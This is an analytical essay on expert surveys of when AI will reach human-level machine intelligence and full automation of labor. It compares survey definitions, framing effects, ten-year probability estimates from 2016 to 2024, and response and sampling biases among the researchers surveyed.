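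The best evidence for this comes from questions about the respondents' own profession. Respondents estimated when a machine, given a one-sentence research question, could carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. The 50% date for that task is earlier than the one for HLMI, while the 50% date for automating the occupation of AI researcher is later. Respondents evidently think their job involves much more than producing papers.

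Even so, this explanation works only on a very generous reading. The definition of HLMI covers every task, and noticing what needs doing is itself a task, though a vague one. The explanation would also have to account for a gap of several decades between the arrival of machines that can do every part of every job and machines that can combine those parts.

Finally, some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests mass unemployment, which would come long after machines were able to do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey's definition excludes deployment. Respondents working through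 a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes could have made the same mistake.

The lead-in questions and the broader reading of "occupation" seem to be the strongest explanations for the late FAOL date, and both could easily contribute. Researchers could separate the two by asking a random group the FAOL question without any lead-in. If the date stayed near the end of the century, the word "occupation" would be the main cause.

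Grace and colleagues also estimated the date of human-level AI in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI date only weak support, because most respondents' areas could reach human level before the slowest few, and both HLMI and FAOL require those areas to reach it too.

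### Different surveys, different targets

Surveys are also hard to compare with one another because their organisers have used the abbreviation HLMI for different events. Müller and Bostrom used one definition, AI Impacts used another, and Zhang and colleagues used a third. In the Zhang survey, where 289 people answered the main forecasting question, HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and meant the point when machines collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

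| | What machines must be able to do | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No condition |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | More cheaply than human workers |
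| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | More cheaply than human workers |

Müller and Bostrom's definition is the easiest to meet in nearly every respect. The machine only has to equal people, in most professions rather than all, and it may cost more than they do. Their "typical human" could even mean someone without the relevant training, which would set a very low bar for a job like surgery. The definition is harder to meet only in that it seems to describe a single system that can do all this work, while the later definitions allow many different machines.

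Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also set an easier target than the AI Impacts surveys. Machines that beat human workers at every task would also beat the median worker at more than 90% of them, so the easier target must be reached first or at the same time. The remaining tasks could delay HLMI for a long time. Suppose every occupation consists of twenty tasks and machines can do nineteen of each. They can then do 95% of all tasks, which meets the easier target, but they can't fully carry out any occupation.

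It is unclear whether respondents notice changes in the definition. In 2019, the new respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had been asked about a harder target, and Zhang and colleagues got a date of 2058 when they reanalysed those answers with the same method. They take this as a sign that opinion was stable. But the 2019 target was easier, so the similar dates could equally mean that researchers had grown more pessimistic, or that most of them answer a general question about human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact definition.

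In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original, harder definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date was 2076, sixteen years later than among the new respondents. We would expect a later date if the definition matters, but this is only a partial check. The survey did not assign the definitions at random, the 49 had already given slightly later dates than the full 2016 sample, and with so few people, chance could explain much of the difference.

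Mixing up the definitions can hide the main puzzle. In its discussion of framing effects, the RAND review attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2023 result and reports that estimates for it and for FAOL differed by 69 years. On that account the gap looks fairly reasonable, since "most professions" is obviously easier than all of them. But the people who answered in 2023 were dating machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. (In its summary, the same review describes HLMI correctly as outperforming humans at every task.)

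A second reason to expect early forecasts from Müller and Bostrom's survey is that it asked only for dates, not for probabilities by given years. In every survey that used both wordings, asking for dates produced earlier forecasts.

### Whether researchers have a stable ten-year forecast

In 2023, random groups of researchers from the same population gave different ten-year probabilities depending on the question. When asked how likely each outcome was within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing), they gave averaged probabilities of 6% for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 18% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing), their answers implied an averaged ten-year probability of nearly 30%. These differences could mean that researchers don't have a ten-year probability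 in mind and form an answer on the spot from whatever the question suggests. Only 7.6% of them said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, because a seemingly unimportant change of wording should not move a well-founded estimate very far. They cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they have quantitative training and know the subject, and the framing effects in surveys of AI researchers are far smaller.

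If each wording distorts the answers in much the same way every time, changes between surveys are informative even though the forecasts in any single survey are not. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts moved earlier whichever wording the organisers used.

The evidence that forecasts moved closer is strongest for the fixed-probabilities framing. Grace and colleagues compared averages that leave out the most extreme answers and found that the 50% date for HLMI came 12.5 years closer (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). They did not report the same test for the fixed-years framing, but other figures show that its date also moved closer. In 2022 the 50% point for the two framings combined was 37 years away. The fixed-years group always gives later dates, so its own figure must have been higher than 37. In 2023 it was 34, a drop of more than three years, only one of which is due to the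 passing of time.

The FAOL forecast also moved earlier, by 48 years. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2050 to 2037 for FAOL, although Grace and colleagues report no significance test for these dates.

The wording affects the size of this change but not its direction. If one wording doubles every predicted wait, it also doubles any shift in those predictions, so "thirteen years earlier" depends on the wording just as "2047" does. This argument also assumes that the wording distorts answers in the same way over time, which is harder to believe after an event like the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when words such as "task" and "AI" may have acquired new associations for respondents.

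The direction in which forecasts moved has also sometimes depended on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164. The FAOL results alone would suggest that researchers had become much more sceptical, even though their HLMI forecasts had hardly changed.

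## How the estimates moved from 2012 to 2024

Estimates based on the published dates put researchers' average forecast of the chance of HLMI within ten years at roughly 11% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 22% in 2023. The December 2024 survey suggests a chance between 25% and 31%. Most of the increase came after the summer of 2022, and it reflects a change of opinion much more than the passing of time. In 2023, at least half of the researchers who answered the HLMI question gave HLMI a 10% or greater chance of arriving within ten years.

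### The dates from each survey

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2022 among all respondents and 2024 among the highly cited authors. The median was around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The typical respondent therefore put the chance of HLMI within ten years at about 10%.

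Those years are medians of individual answers about an easier version of HLMI, while the ESPAI dates come from an averaged curve, so the two sets don't form one series. The ESPAI dates in the table come from Grace and colleagues for 2016 to 2023 and from Portfolio.hu for 2024. The Portfolio.hu article gives only the 50% dates.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
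|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

Two of these dates differ slightly between accounts. Grace and colleagues give 2138 for FAOL in their table of the 2016 results but 2136 in their text. For the 2022 survey, they list 2060 as the 50% date for HLMI but also describe it as 37 years away, which implies 2059, the year Portfolio.hu reports. Neither discrepancy changes the ten-year figures by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

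The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues falls between the first two ESPAI rounds. Its new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, though its target was easier to meet than ESPAI's. These three surveys, spanning six years, produced almost the same 50% date. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in the next ESPAI round and another five in the round after that.

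The 50% date for FAOL took a less regular path, moving later in 2022 and much earlier in the two rounds after that. The later date in 2022 deserves little weight, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The HLMI dates come from larger groups: 259 responses in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. (The 2016 counts include some invalid answers.)

The 10% date for HLMI moved four years later between 2016 and 2022 and then only two years earlier in 2023, so it was still later than it had been in 2016. Grace and colleagues note the same of the 10% date for FAOL. Researchers had not become more cautious about the near future over those seven years, although these dates alone might suggest it. The arithmetic below explains the discrepancy.

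### The chance within ten years

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the end of the ten-year period fell between the 10% date and the 50% date for HLMI. A straight line between those two points therefore gives a rough ten-year probability:

$$p(t)\approx 10\%+40\%\times\frac{t-t_{10}}{t_{50}-t_{10}}$$

These estimates assume that the probability rises at a constant rate from 10% to 50% between each survey's 10% and 50% dates. In the 2016 survey, those dates were 2025 and 2061. Ten years after the survey is 2026, one year into that 36-year gap, so the estimate is 10% plus a thirty-sixth of 40 percentage points, or about 11%. For the 2022 survey, the ten-year point is three years into a 31-year gap, which gives about 14%. For the 2023 survey, it is six years into a 20-year gap, which gives 22%.

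The real curves are not straight. Adamczewski found that the averaged curve for 2023 reached 20% in 2031, when the straight line gives only 18%. The line is slightly low because the curve climbs faster just after the 10% date than it does later. A line through his point gives the figure of about 24% used earlier for 2033. The estimate for 2022 is probably a little low for the same reason, but the one for 2016 should be close, because 2026 is only a year past a published point. The published dates are also whole years, and rounding can shift each estimate by a percentage point or so. Comparisons between surveys below use the straight-line figures, so that the same small error affects both sides.

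For the 2024 survey the 50% date is 2042, and the estimate for 2034 depends, though not very strongly, on a 10% date that the Portfolio.hu article does not give. The line between the two dates would give 31% if the 10% date were 2025, 29% if it were 2027, as in the previous round, and 25% if it were 2029. A 10% date later than 2029 seems very unlikely, because the 50% dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier in this round.

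The chance of FAOL within ten years has been much lower in every round. FAOL reached a 10% probability at twenty years in the 2016 survey, twenty-eight in 2022 and fourteen in 2023, so its ten-year probability was below 10% each time. If the probability rises evenly from zero to 10% over those periods, the ten-year figures were about 5%, 4% and 7%. The 7% estimate is close to the average answer of 6% from the people who stated probabilities in 2023.

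A comparison with the 2023 round suggests a slightly higher figure for 2024. In 2023, the 10% date for FAOL was about 15% of the way to the 50% date. If the same was true in 2024, when the 50% date was 74 years away, the 10% date was about eleven years away and the ten-year probability was about 9%. That figure depends on a guess about the shape of the curve and could easily be a few percentage points too high or too low.

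### How many researchers gave ten percent or more

These averages don't show how many respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and Grace and colleagues do not report that share. They do report how many gave at least a 10% chance to certain effects of advanced AI, and these figures are easy to mistake for forecasts of when it will arrive. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, and between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

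In the 2012–13 survey, ten years ahead meant 2022 or 2023. The median year by which all respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance was 2022, so at least half of them gave it a 10% chance or more within ten years. Among the highly cited authors, the median was 2024, just outside the period, so at most half of them did. The true difference between these groups may be small. If many answers were close to the ten-year mark, shares of 52% and 48% would be enough to produce those medians.

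The published dates for 2016 and 2022 come from an average, so they give almost no information about the share of respondents who put the chance at ten percent or more. By the formula given earlier, that share was at least about 1% in 2016 and at least about 4% in 2022, but the formula sets no upper limit.

In the 2023 survey, at least half of the respondents to each version of the question put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 10% or more. Among those who stated probabilities, the middle 70% of ten-year answers ran from 0% to 50%. A sizeable minority, at least 15%, therefore answered zero, so at most 85% can have answered 10% or more. Another sizeable minority, also at least 15%, put the chance at 50% or higher.

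The true share for this group may be near the bottom of the 50% to 85% range, because the median was exactly 10% and a slightly lower median would have put the share below half. On a different question in 2024, according to Portfolio.hu, researchers gave an average probability of 18.2% to extinction or a similar loss of human power, and 51% of them gave 10% or more. The ten-year answers for HLMI in 2023 had almost the same average, 18.3%. The two sets of answers may be distributed differently, but the comparison shows that an average of about 18% is compatible with a share of only just over half.

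Respondents who gave dates were probably further above the halfway mark. Their median 10% date was only five years away, so someone could be a good deal more cautious than the typical respondent and still answer ten years or fewer. Their mean answer, 41 years, gives an idea of how widely the dates were spread. Suppose that the answers follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large. The ratio of mean to median then fixes the spread:

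$$\sigma=\sqrt{2\ln(41/5)}\approx 2.05$$

The share of answers at ten years or fewer is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(10/5)}{2.05}\right)\approx 63\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A handful of very distant dates can inflate the mean, in which case the other answers lie closer together and the share is higher. With half the spread it would be 75%.

A reasonable guess for both groups together in 2023 is around 60%, though the published figures show only that the share was at least half. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised answers public, and in December 2024 AI Impacts announced open-source code for reanalysing them. Counting the raw answers of ten percent or more, separately for each version of the question, would give the actual share for that year.

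For FAOL, the share in 2023 was at most half, as the raw medians also showed. The 50% dates from 2024 don't limit what the share could be for either event. The HLMI forecast moved to an earlier date in the 2024 round, so a fall in the share to below half would be surprising, but an average can move without many people crossing the threshold.

### Changed opinions and the passing of time

The ten-year period ends in 2032 for people surveyed in 2022 and in 2033 for those surveyed in 2023. The later end date adds some probability even if nobody has changed their mind. The 2022 curve gives 14% by 2032 and 15% by 2033, while the 2023 curve gives 22% by 2033. About one point of the eight-point rise between the surveys therefore comes from the later end date, and about seven come from revised opinions.

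Even that one point is probably too much, because the ten-year period also loses a year at its start. Respondents in 2022 had put a little probability on HLMI arriving almost at once. If their 10% for the years up to 2029 was spread evenly, about 1.4% of it fell in the first year. That year then passed without HLMI. Someone who kept exactly the same view would have struck out the 1.4% and rescaled the rest:

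$$P(T\le 2033\mid T>2023)=\frac{F(2033)-F(2023)}{1-F(2023)}\approx\frac{15.2\%-1.4\%}{98.6\%}\approx 14\%$$

Her ten-year probability is the same as it was a year before, because the probability she gained at the end of the period equals what she lost at the start. On this stricter accounting, revised estimates explain the whole rise.

The choice between the two methods hardly matters over one year, but between 2016 and 2022 it determines whether researchers seem to have become more or less sceptical. Comparing the curves directly suggests they became more sceptical, since the 2016 curve gives HLMI an 18% chance by 2032 and the 2022 curve gives it 14%. However, on the same assumption of an even spread, nearly 7% of the 2016 curve's probability fell in the six years before the 2022 survey. Excluding those years leaves a 12% chance for the decade to 2032 if views had not changed since 2016,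 slightly below the 14% that respondents gave in 2022.

The two-point difference is too small to mean much, because it depends on straight lines drawn through rounded dates and neither survey had a large sample. Researchers' view of the coming ten years probably changed little between 2016 and 2022.

The same correction explains why the 10% date for HLMI was later in 2023 than in 2016. Someone who in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and then saw seven of those nine years pass without it, could not reasonably keep that date. If the rest of her view had not changed, her 10% date in 2023 would have been about 2031. The 2023 survey's date was 2027, which is two years later than the 2016 date but about four years earlier than an unchanged view would have produced.

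Forecasts for narrower milestones also did not generally move earlier before 2022. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 questionnaire with the later rounds and found that the forecasts had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three. Three of the four named occupations (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson) also had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while AI researcher had an earlier one. Part of this is again due to time passing, since forecasters have to postpone anything that has not yet happened. Even so, it is evidence against a steady shift in opinion over the years before the jump in 2023.

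The 50% date is easier to interpret because respondents had put little probability on the years that have since passed. Portfolio.hu points out that the wait for an even chance of HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the 2024 survey. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 are due to the date moving from 2061 to 2042, and it moved 18 of those years after 2022.

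### Was the shift between 2022 and 2023 real?

A thirteen-year change in about fourteen months raises the suspicion that something other than opinion had changed. Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain it. They compared averages that left out the most extreme answers (Yuen's test), and drew repeated random samples from the data to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The p-value for the 50% date of HLMI was 0.0001, meaning chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in ten thousand tries if opinion had not changed. For FAOL it was 0.0052.

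They tested 39 milestones, so we would expect about two to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Thirteen did, all toward earlier dates: HLMI, FAOL, seven of the 32 narrow tasks, and all the occupation questions except truck driver. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a strict way to allow for chance, lowers it to about 0.0013, and only HLMI passes. The shift in the HLMI forecast is therefore the best-supported change in the series, while the change in FAOL is likely but less certain.

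The test covers only the 50% dates in one framing, but a rough calculation can extend it to the ten-year probability. If individual ten-year probabilities have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which fits a middle 70% running from 0% to 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two surveys is

$$25\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{461}+\frac{1}{1714}}\approx 1.3\ \text{points}$$

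The eight-point rise is about six times its standard error, so chance in who answered is a very poor explanation for it. The same calculation for the rise of about three points between 2016 and 2022 gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so chance could easily have produced that rise.

The organisers had also widened the survey from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six. If researchers publishing at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the estimated date would have moved without anyone changing their opinion.

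To check this, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 participants into 1,895 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 who had not. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. The second group made up about 42% of the sample, so adding it can account for only about a tenth of a year of the thirteen-year shift.

For full automation of labor (FAOL), the two groups' estimates differed by 6.3 years. By the same reasoning, the wider set of venues could account for about two and a half years of the 48-year change. For most of the narrower milestones, the groups differed by less than half a year. The largest gap among these milestones was 4.5 years, for playing every Atari game better than professional testers.

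Other changes in the sample are harder to rule out one by one, but they would have to be very large to explain the shift. The biggest difference Grace and colleagues found between groups was that respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Even if that group had made up none of the 2022 sample and all of the 2023 sample, the date would have moved by less than it did.

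These surveys don't show whether individual researchers changed their minds, because each round invites people who published in the chosen venues the previous year. The 2023 sample therefore included newcomers to a fast-growing field and left out people who had stopped publishing in those venues. Surveying the same people again could separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. The only survey in this period that did so was a small follow-up by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, well before the shift, and it found no sign of a move to earlier dates. Still, turnover over fourteen months seems unlikely to explain much of a change this large, especially as Grace and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' time in the field and their HLMI forecasts.

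It is also odd that the forecasts for individual tasks moved so little. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Some of the contrast with HLMI is unavoidable, because most of the tasks already had 50% dates within about ten years and so could not move thirteen years closer. But if every wait had shortened by a third, roughly as HLMI's did, many of the tasks would have moved more than they did.

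Researchers may have become more willing to believe that the remaining distance to HLMI was short, without greatly changing their view of what AI would do in the next few years. The largest shift among the named occupations fits this reading. Among respondents who gave dates, the 50% date for automating the work of an AI researcher came about 22 years closer (95% confidence interval 9 to 35 years), while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. Machines that could do AI research would speed up later progress, so anyone who now expects them sooner has reason to expect HLMI sooner too. It is unknown whether respondents reasoned this way, because the two questions went to different people.

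### The 2024 round

The 2024 survey continued in the same direction at a slower pace. The 2023 curve, adjusted for one more year without HLMI, gives about 22% for the decade from 2024 to 2034. The 2024 survey gives between 25% and 31%, so revision added three to nine points. The range is wide because the 10% date is missing. If respondents had left that date at 2027, the addition would be about seven points, nearly as large as the one between 2022 and 2023. The headline dates would obscure that similarity, because they moved five years in the 2024 survey and thirteen in the 2023 survey.

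Moving the 50% date five years earlier raises the probability for the 2030s more when the date is already close. A move from 2060 to 2055 would add little, but a move from 2047 to 2042 adds a good deal, because half of the probability then has to fit into the 18 years after 2024.

The 2023 and 2024 rounds drew on the same six venues, which makes them more comparable in that respect than the previous pair. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers excluded people from the 2024 analysis whom they had invited by mistake. Even with the 1,580 respondents who remained, a real change of seven points in the ten-year probability would be easy to distinguish from chance, but a change of three points might not be, depending on how many people received the HLMI question.

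No later survey has used the same question with the same kind of sample. The closest recent one is the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech.ro, two-thirds of them thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but the poll's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the definition of HLMI.

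## How the answer depends on who is asked

The ESPAI forecasts come from people who had published at a few leading venues and chose to answer an emailed survey. About one in seven of those invited responded in 2023, and about one in ten in December 2024. Groups assembled in other ways give dates that differ by decades. In February 2026, the median AI-safety leader in one survey expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. That spring, the median expert on a large forecasting panel named 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The gap comes partly from different definitions of AGI and partly from differences between the people asked.

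### Invitations and response rates

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The response rate in the 2022 round was 17%.

In a pilot, the organisers offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and no reward to another 5%. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders. Fifty dollars for about 16 minutes is good pay for a doctoral student but makes little difference to a senior scientist at a technology company, so the reward may have attracted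 more students.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more before deciding whether to take part.

According to Portfolio.hu, in December 2024 the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), some from people they had invited by mistake.

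These rates are ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but only about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods offers a closer comparison: a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 50% larger, had a response rate of 4%. But an ordinary rate isn't evidence that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, since other surveys face the same problem.

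### Who chose to answer

A survey about the future of AI may attract people who expect that future to be dramatic. The RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Rewording the invitation could not fully fix this, because optimists may also be more likely to go into AI. In that case, they would be overrepresented even if every invited researcher responded.

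Some well-known researchers did not take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and he disliked being told to assume that someone would eventually build HLMI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract more junior people, who get fewer emails, and people keen to be heard.

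Dietterich's reason is more worrying for the HLMI forecast than Mitchell's. The questions that required people to assume HLMI were about its consequences, not its date, but they could still put off anyone who doubts that it will come. Doubters would have given a low ten-year probability, so each one who drops out raises the average. Mitchell's reason is unrelated to timelines, so it distorts the forecast only if busy people forecast differently from people with time to spare.

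A simple calculation shows how strong the tendency would have to be. Let *r* be the share of respondents who give HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years, and suppose such people are *k* times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. The share among all the authors is then

$$s=\frac{r}{r+k(1-r)}$$

If *r* is 60%, the rough estimate for 2023, the true share is 50% when *k* is 1.5, 43% when *k* is 2, and 23% when *k* is 5. So a moderate tendency would be enough to turn a majority into an even split, but only a very strong one would make the view rare.

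Grace and colleagues checked for such a tendency in several ways. They can roughly estimate how much people like Dietterich could have changed the results, because they know how many recipients opened the survey and left. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have given HLMI no chance within ten years, including them would only lower the average from about 24% to about 20%. About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the 2022 round, only 73% finished.

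Dedicated enthusiasts can't account for most of the forecast, because only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of that group had been certain that HLMI would come within ten years, the average for everyone else would be about 18%. If the group had averaged 50%, that figure would be about 22%.

But "a great deal" was only the top answer, meant for people with a particular interest in the subject. The next answer, "a lot", meant having thought enough to hold views of one's own. On a similar question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose the top answer. The appendix to the 2023 results reports that 1,113 people, or 40% of all respondents, chose one of the top two answers and 621 chose one of the bottom two. Other figures in that table conflict with a second table in the same appendix, and part of the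 conflict disappears if someone swapped the two groups by accident. In that case, 22% chose one of the top two answers. Either way, well over 10.3% of respondents had a serious prior interest in the subject.

Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about timing, so these enthusiasts had a limited effect on the average. Nobody knows whether they were over-represented, because there is no corresponding figure for the people who didn't answer. If that figure was 2%, enthusiasts were nearly four times as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

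AI Impacts also argues that people with a strong interest in AI risk didn't produce the survey's median answer about risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar loss of power, the same as the whole sample. The public data allow the same comparison for HLMI, which would be just as informative.

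Response rates do not seem to have depended much on whether recipients could recognise the organisers and guess what the survey was about. In 2022, Katja Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. Before the later reminders, every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

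Grace and colleagues made the most direct check by comparing public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average recipient, which fits Mitchell's guess about junior people. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average recipient.

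The checks cover only traits that are visible from outside, so they can't detect whether a researcher's opinion of HLMI affects the chance of a response. Two academics of the same age, region and citation count can disagree completely about the next ten years, and the one who finds the question exciting may be more likely to click the link. Even a slight tendency of this kind across the whole sample would be enough to bias the result. Response rates differ by factors of about 1.5 or 1.6 by employer and gender, so a *k* of 1.5 for opinion is plausible, although there is no evidence that it is that high.

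Grace acknowledges that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If a higher payment brought in many more people and their forecasts were no later than the rest, the worry would largely go away. In 2024 the organisers also gave non-respondents a link to quickly explain their refusal. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said their reasons included wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. From this Grace takes 10% as a very rough figure for the share of non-respondents who stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If it were true of the 2023 round, and all of those people gave HLMI a ten-year probability of zero, the average would fall from 24% to 22%.

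The lower response rate in 2024, down from 14% of all addresses to 10%, also affects the trend. Suppose half of the authors give HLMI an average ten-year probability of 40% and the other half 8%, so that the true average is 24% in both years. If the first half responded at a rate of 14% both times and the second half's rate fell from 14% to 7%, the measured average would rise to about 29% without anyone changing their mind. That is within the 25% to 31% range estimated for the 2024 survey.

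Nothing suggests that sceptics lost interest so much faster than everyone else, and the mistaken invitations make the 2024 response rate hard to interpret. Still, the rise between 2023 and 2024 is less certain than the rise between 2022 and 2023, when the response rate hardly changed.

### Region and seniority

Researchers may not realise how far apart they are on timing. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Yet their ten-year probabilities for HLMI varied widely.

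The largest known difference between groups is regional. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the Asian group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, and the North American group within 74 years. In 2023, the gap between the Asian group and everyone else was 11 years. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 comparison group includes Europeans and others and the 2016 sample was much smaller.

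Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation than simple optimism is that the Asian group expects AI to become more powerful, for better or worse. In 2023 its median probability was higher than the North American group's for both extremely good long-run outcomes (15% against 10%) and human extinction or a similar loss of power (10% against 5%). The grouping is also weak evidence about competition between countries, since many people who studied in China or India now work in the United States or Europe.

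People from Asia answered the survey less often, so their earlier forecasts get too little weight. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share was about 46%. Because they expect HLMI 11 years sooner, adding the missing seven percentage points would move the overall date about 0.8 years earlier. This bias makes the published forecast slightly too late, which is the opposite of the usual objection to it.

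Seniority seems to matter less. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. Those tests were small, however, with between 53 and 63 people in each of the four citation groups. With the standard deviation of 25 percentage points assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

$$25\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{57}}\approx 4.7\ \text{points}$$

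A gap of eight points between the most and least cited researchers could therefore easily go undetected. The result rules out little more than a very large difference between senior and junior researchers.

### Researchers at frontier companies

Non-respondents were also much more likely than respondents to work in industry, but this probably has little effect on the average. Suppose 30% of non-respondents and 18% of respondents work in industry, which matches the ratio that Grace and colleagues found. If industry researchers' average ten-year probability were ten points higher than academics', weighting them correctly would raise the overall average by about one point.

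"Industry" covers every employer from banks to chip makers, but the more interesting group is the few people who build the most advanced models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers of the 2024 survey think the sample probably includes too few of them, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where the organisers find people to invite. Higher payments or better reminders can't fix this, because researchers who publish nothing are never invited.

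There is some evidence that researchers at frontier companies and universities have different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from the two groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth by automating AI research. The company researchers may therefore expect HLMI sooner, but the interviews don't provide forecasts comparable with the ESPAI figures, and 25 people chosen for their prominence are not a representative sample of either group.

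The frontier researchers the public hears from are even less typical. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The non-profit Palisade Research published the interviews in 2026. It approached people through its own contacts, and acknowledges that most who agreed had something they wanted to say and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

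Adding the missing researchers in proportion to their numbers would not change the ESPAI forecast very much. Suppose they make up 2% of the sample but should make up 10%, and that they give HLMI an average 60% chance of arriving within ten years, while everyone else gives it 28%. Correcting the shares would raise the overall average from 28.6% to 31.2%.

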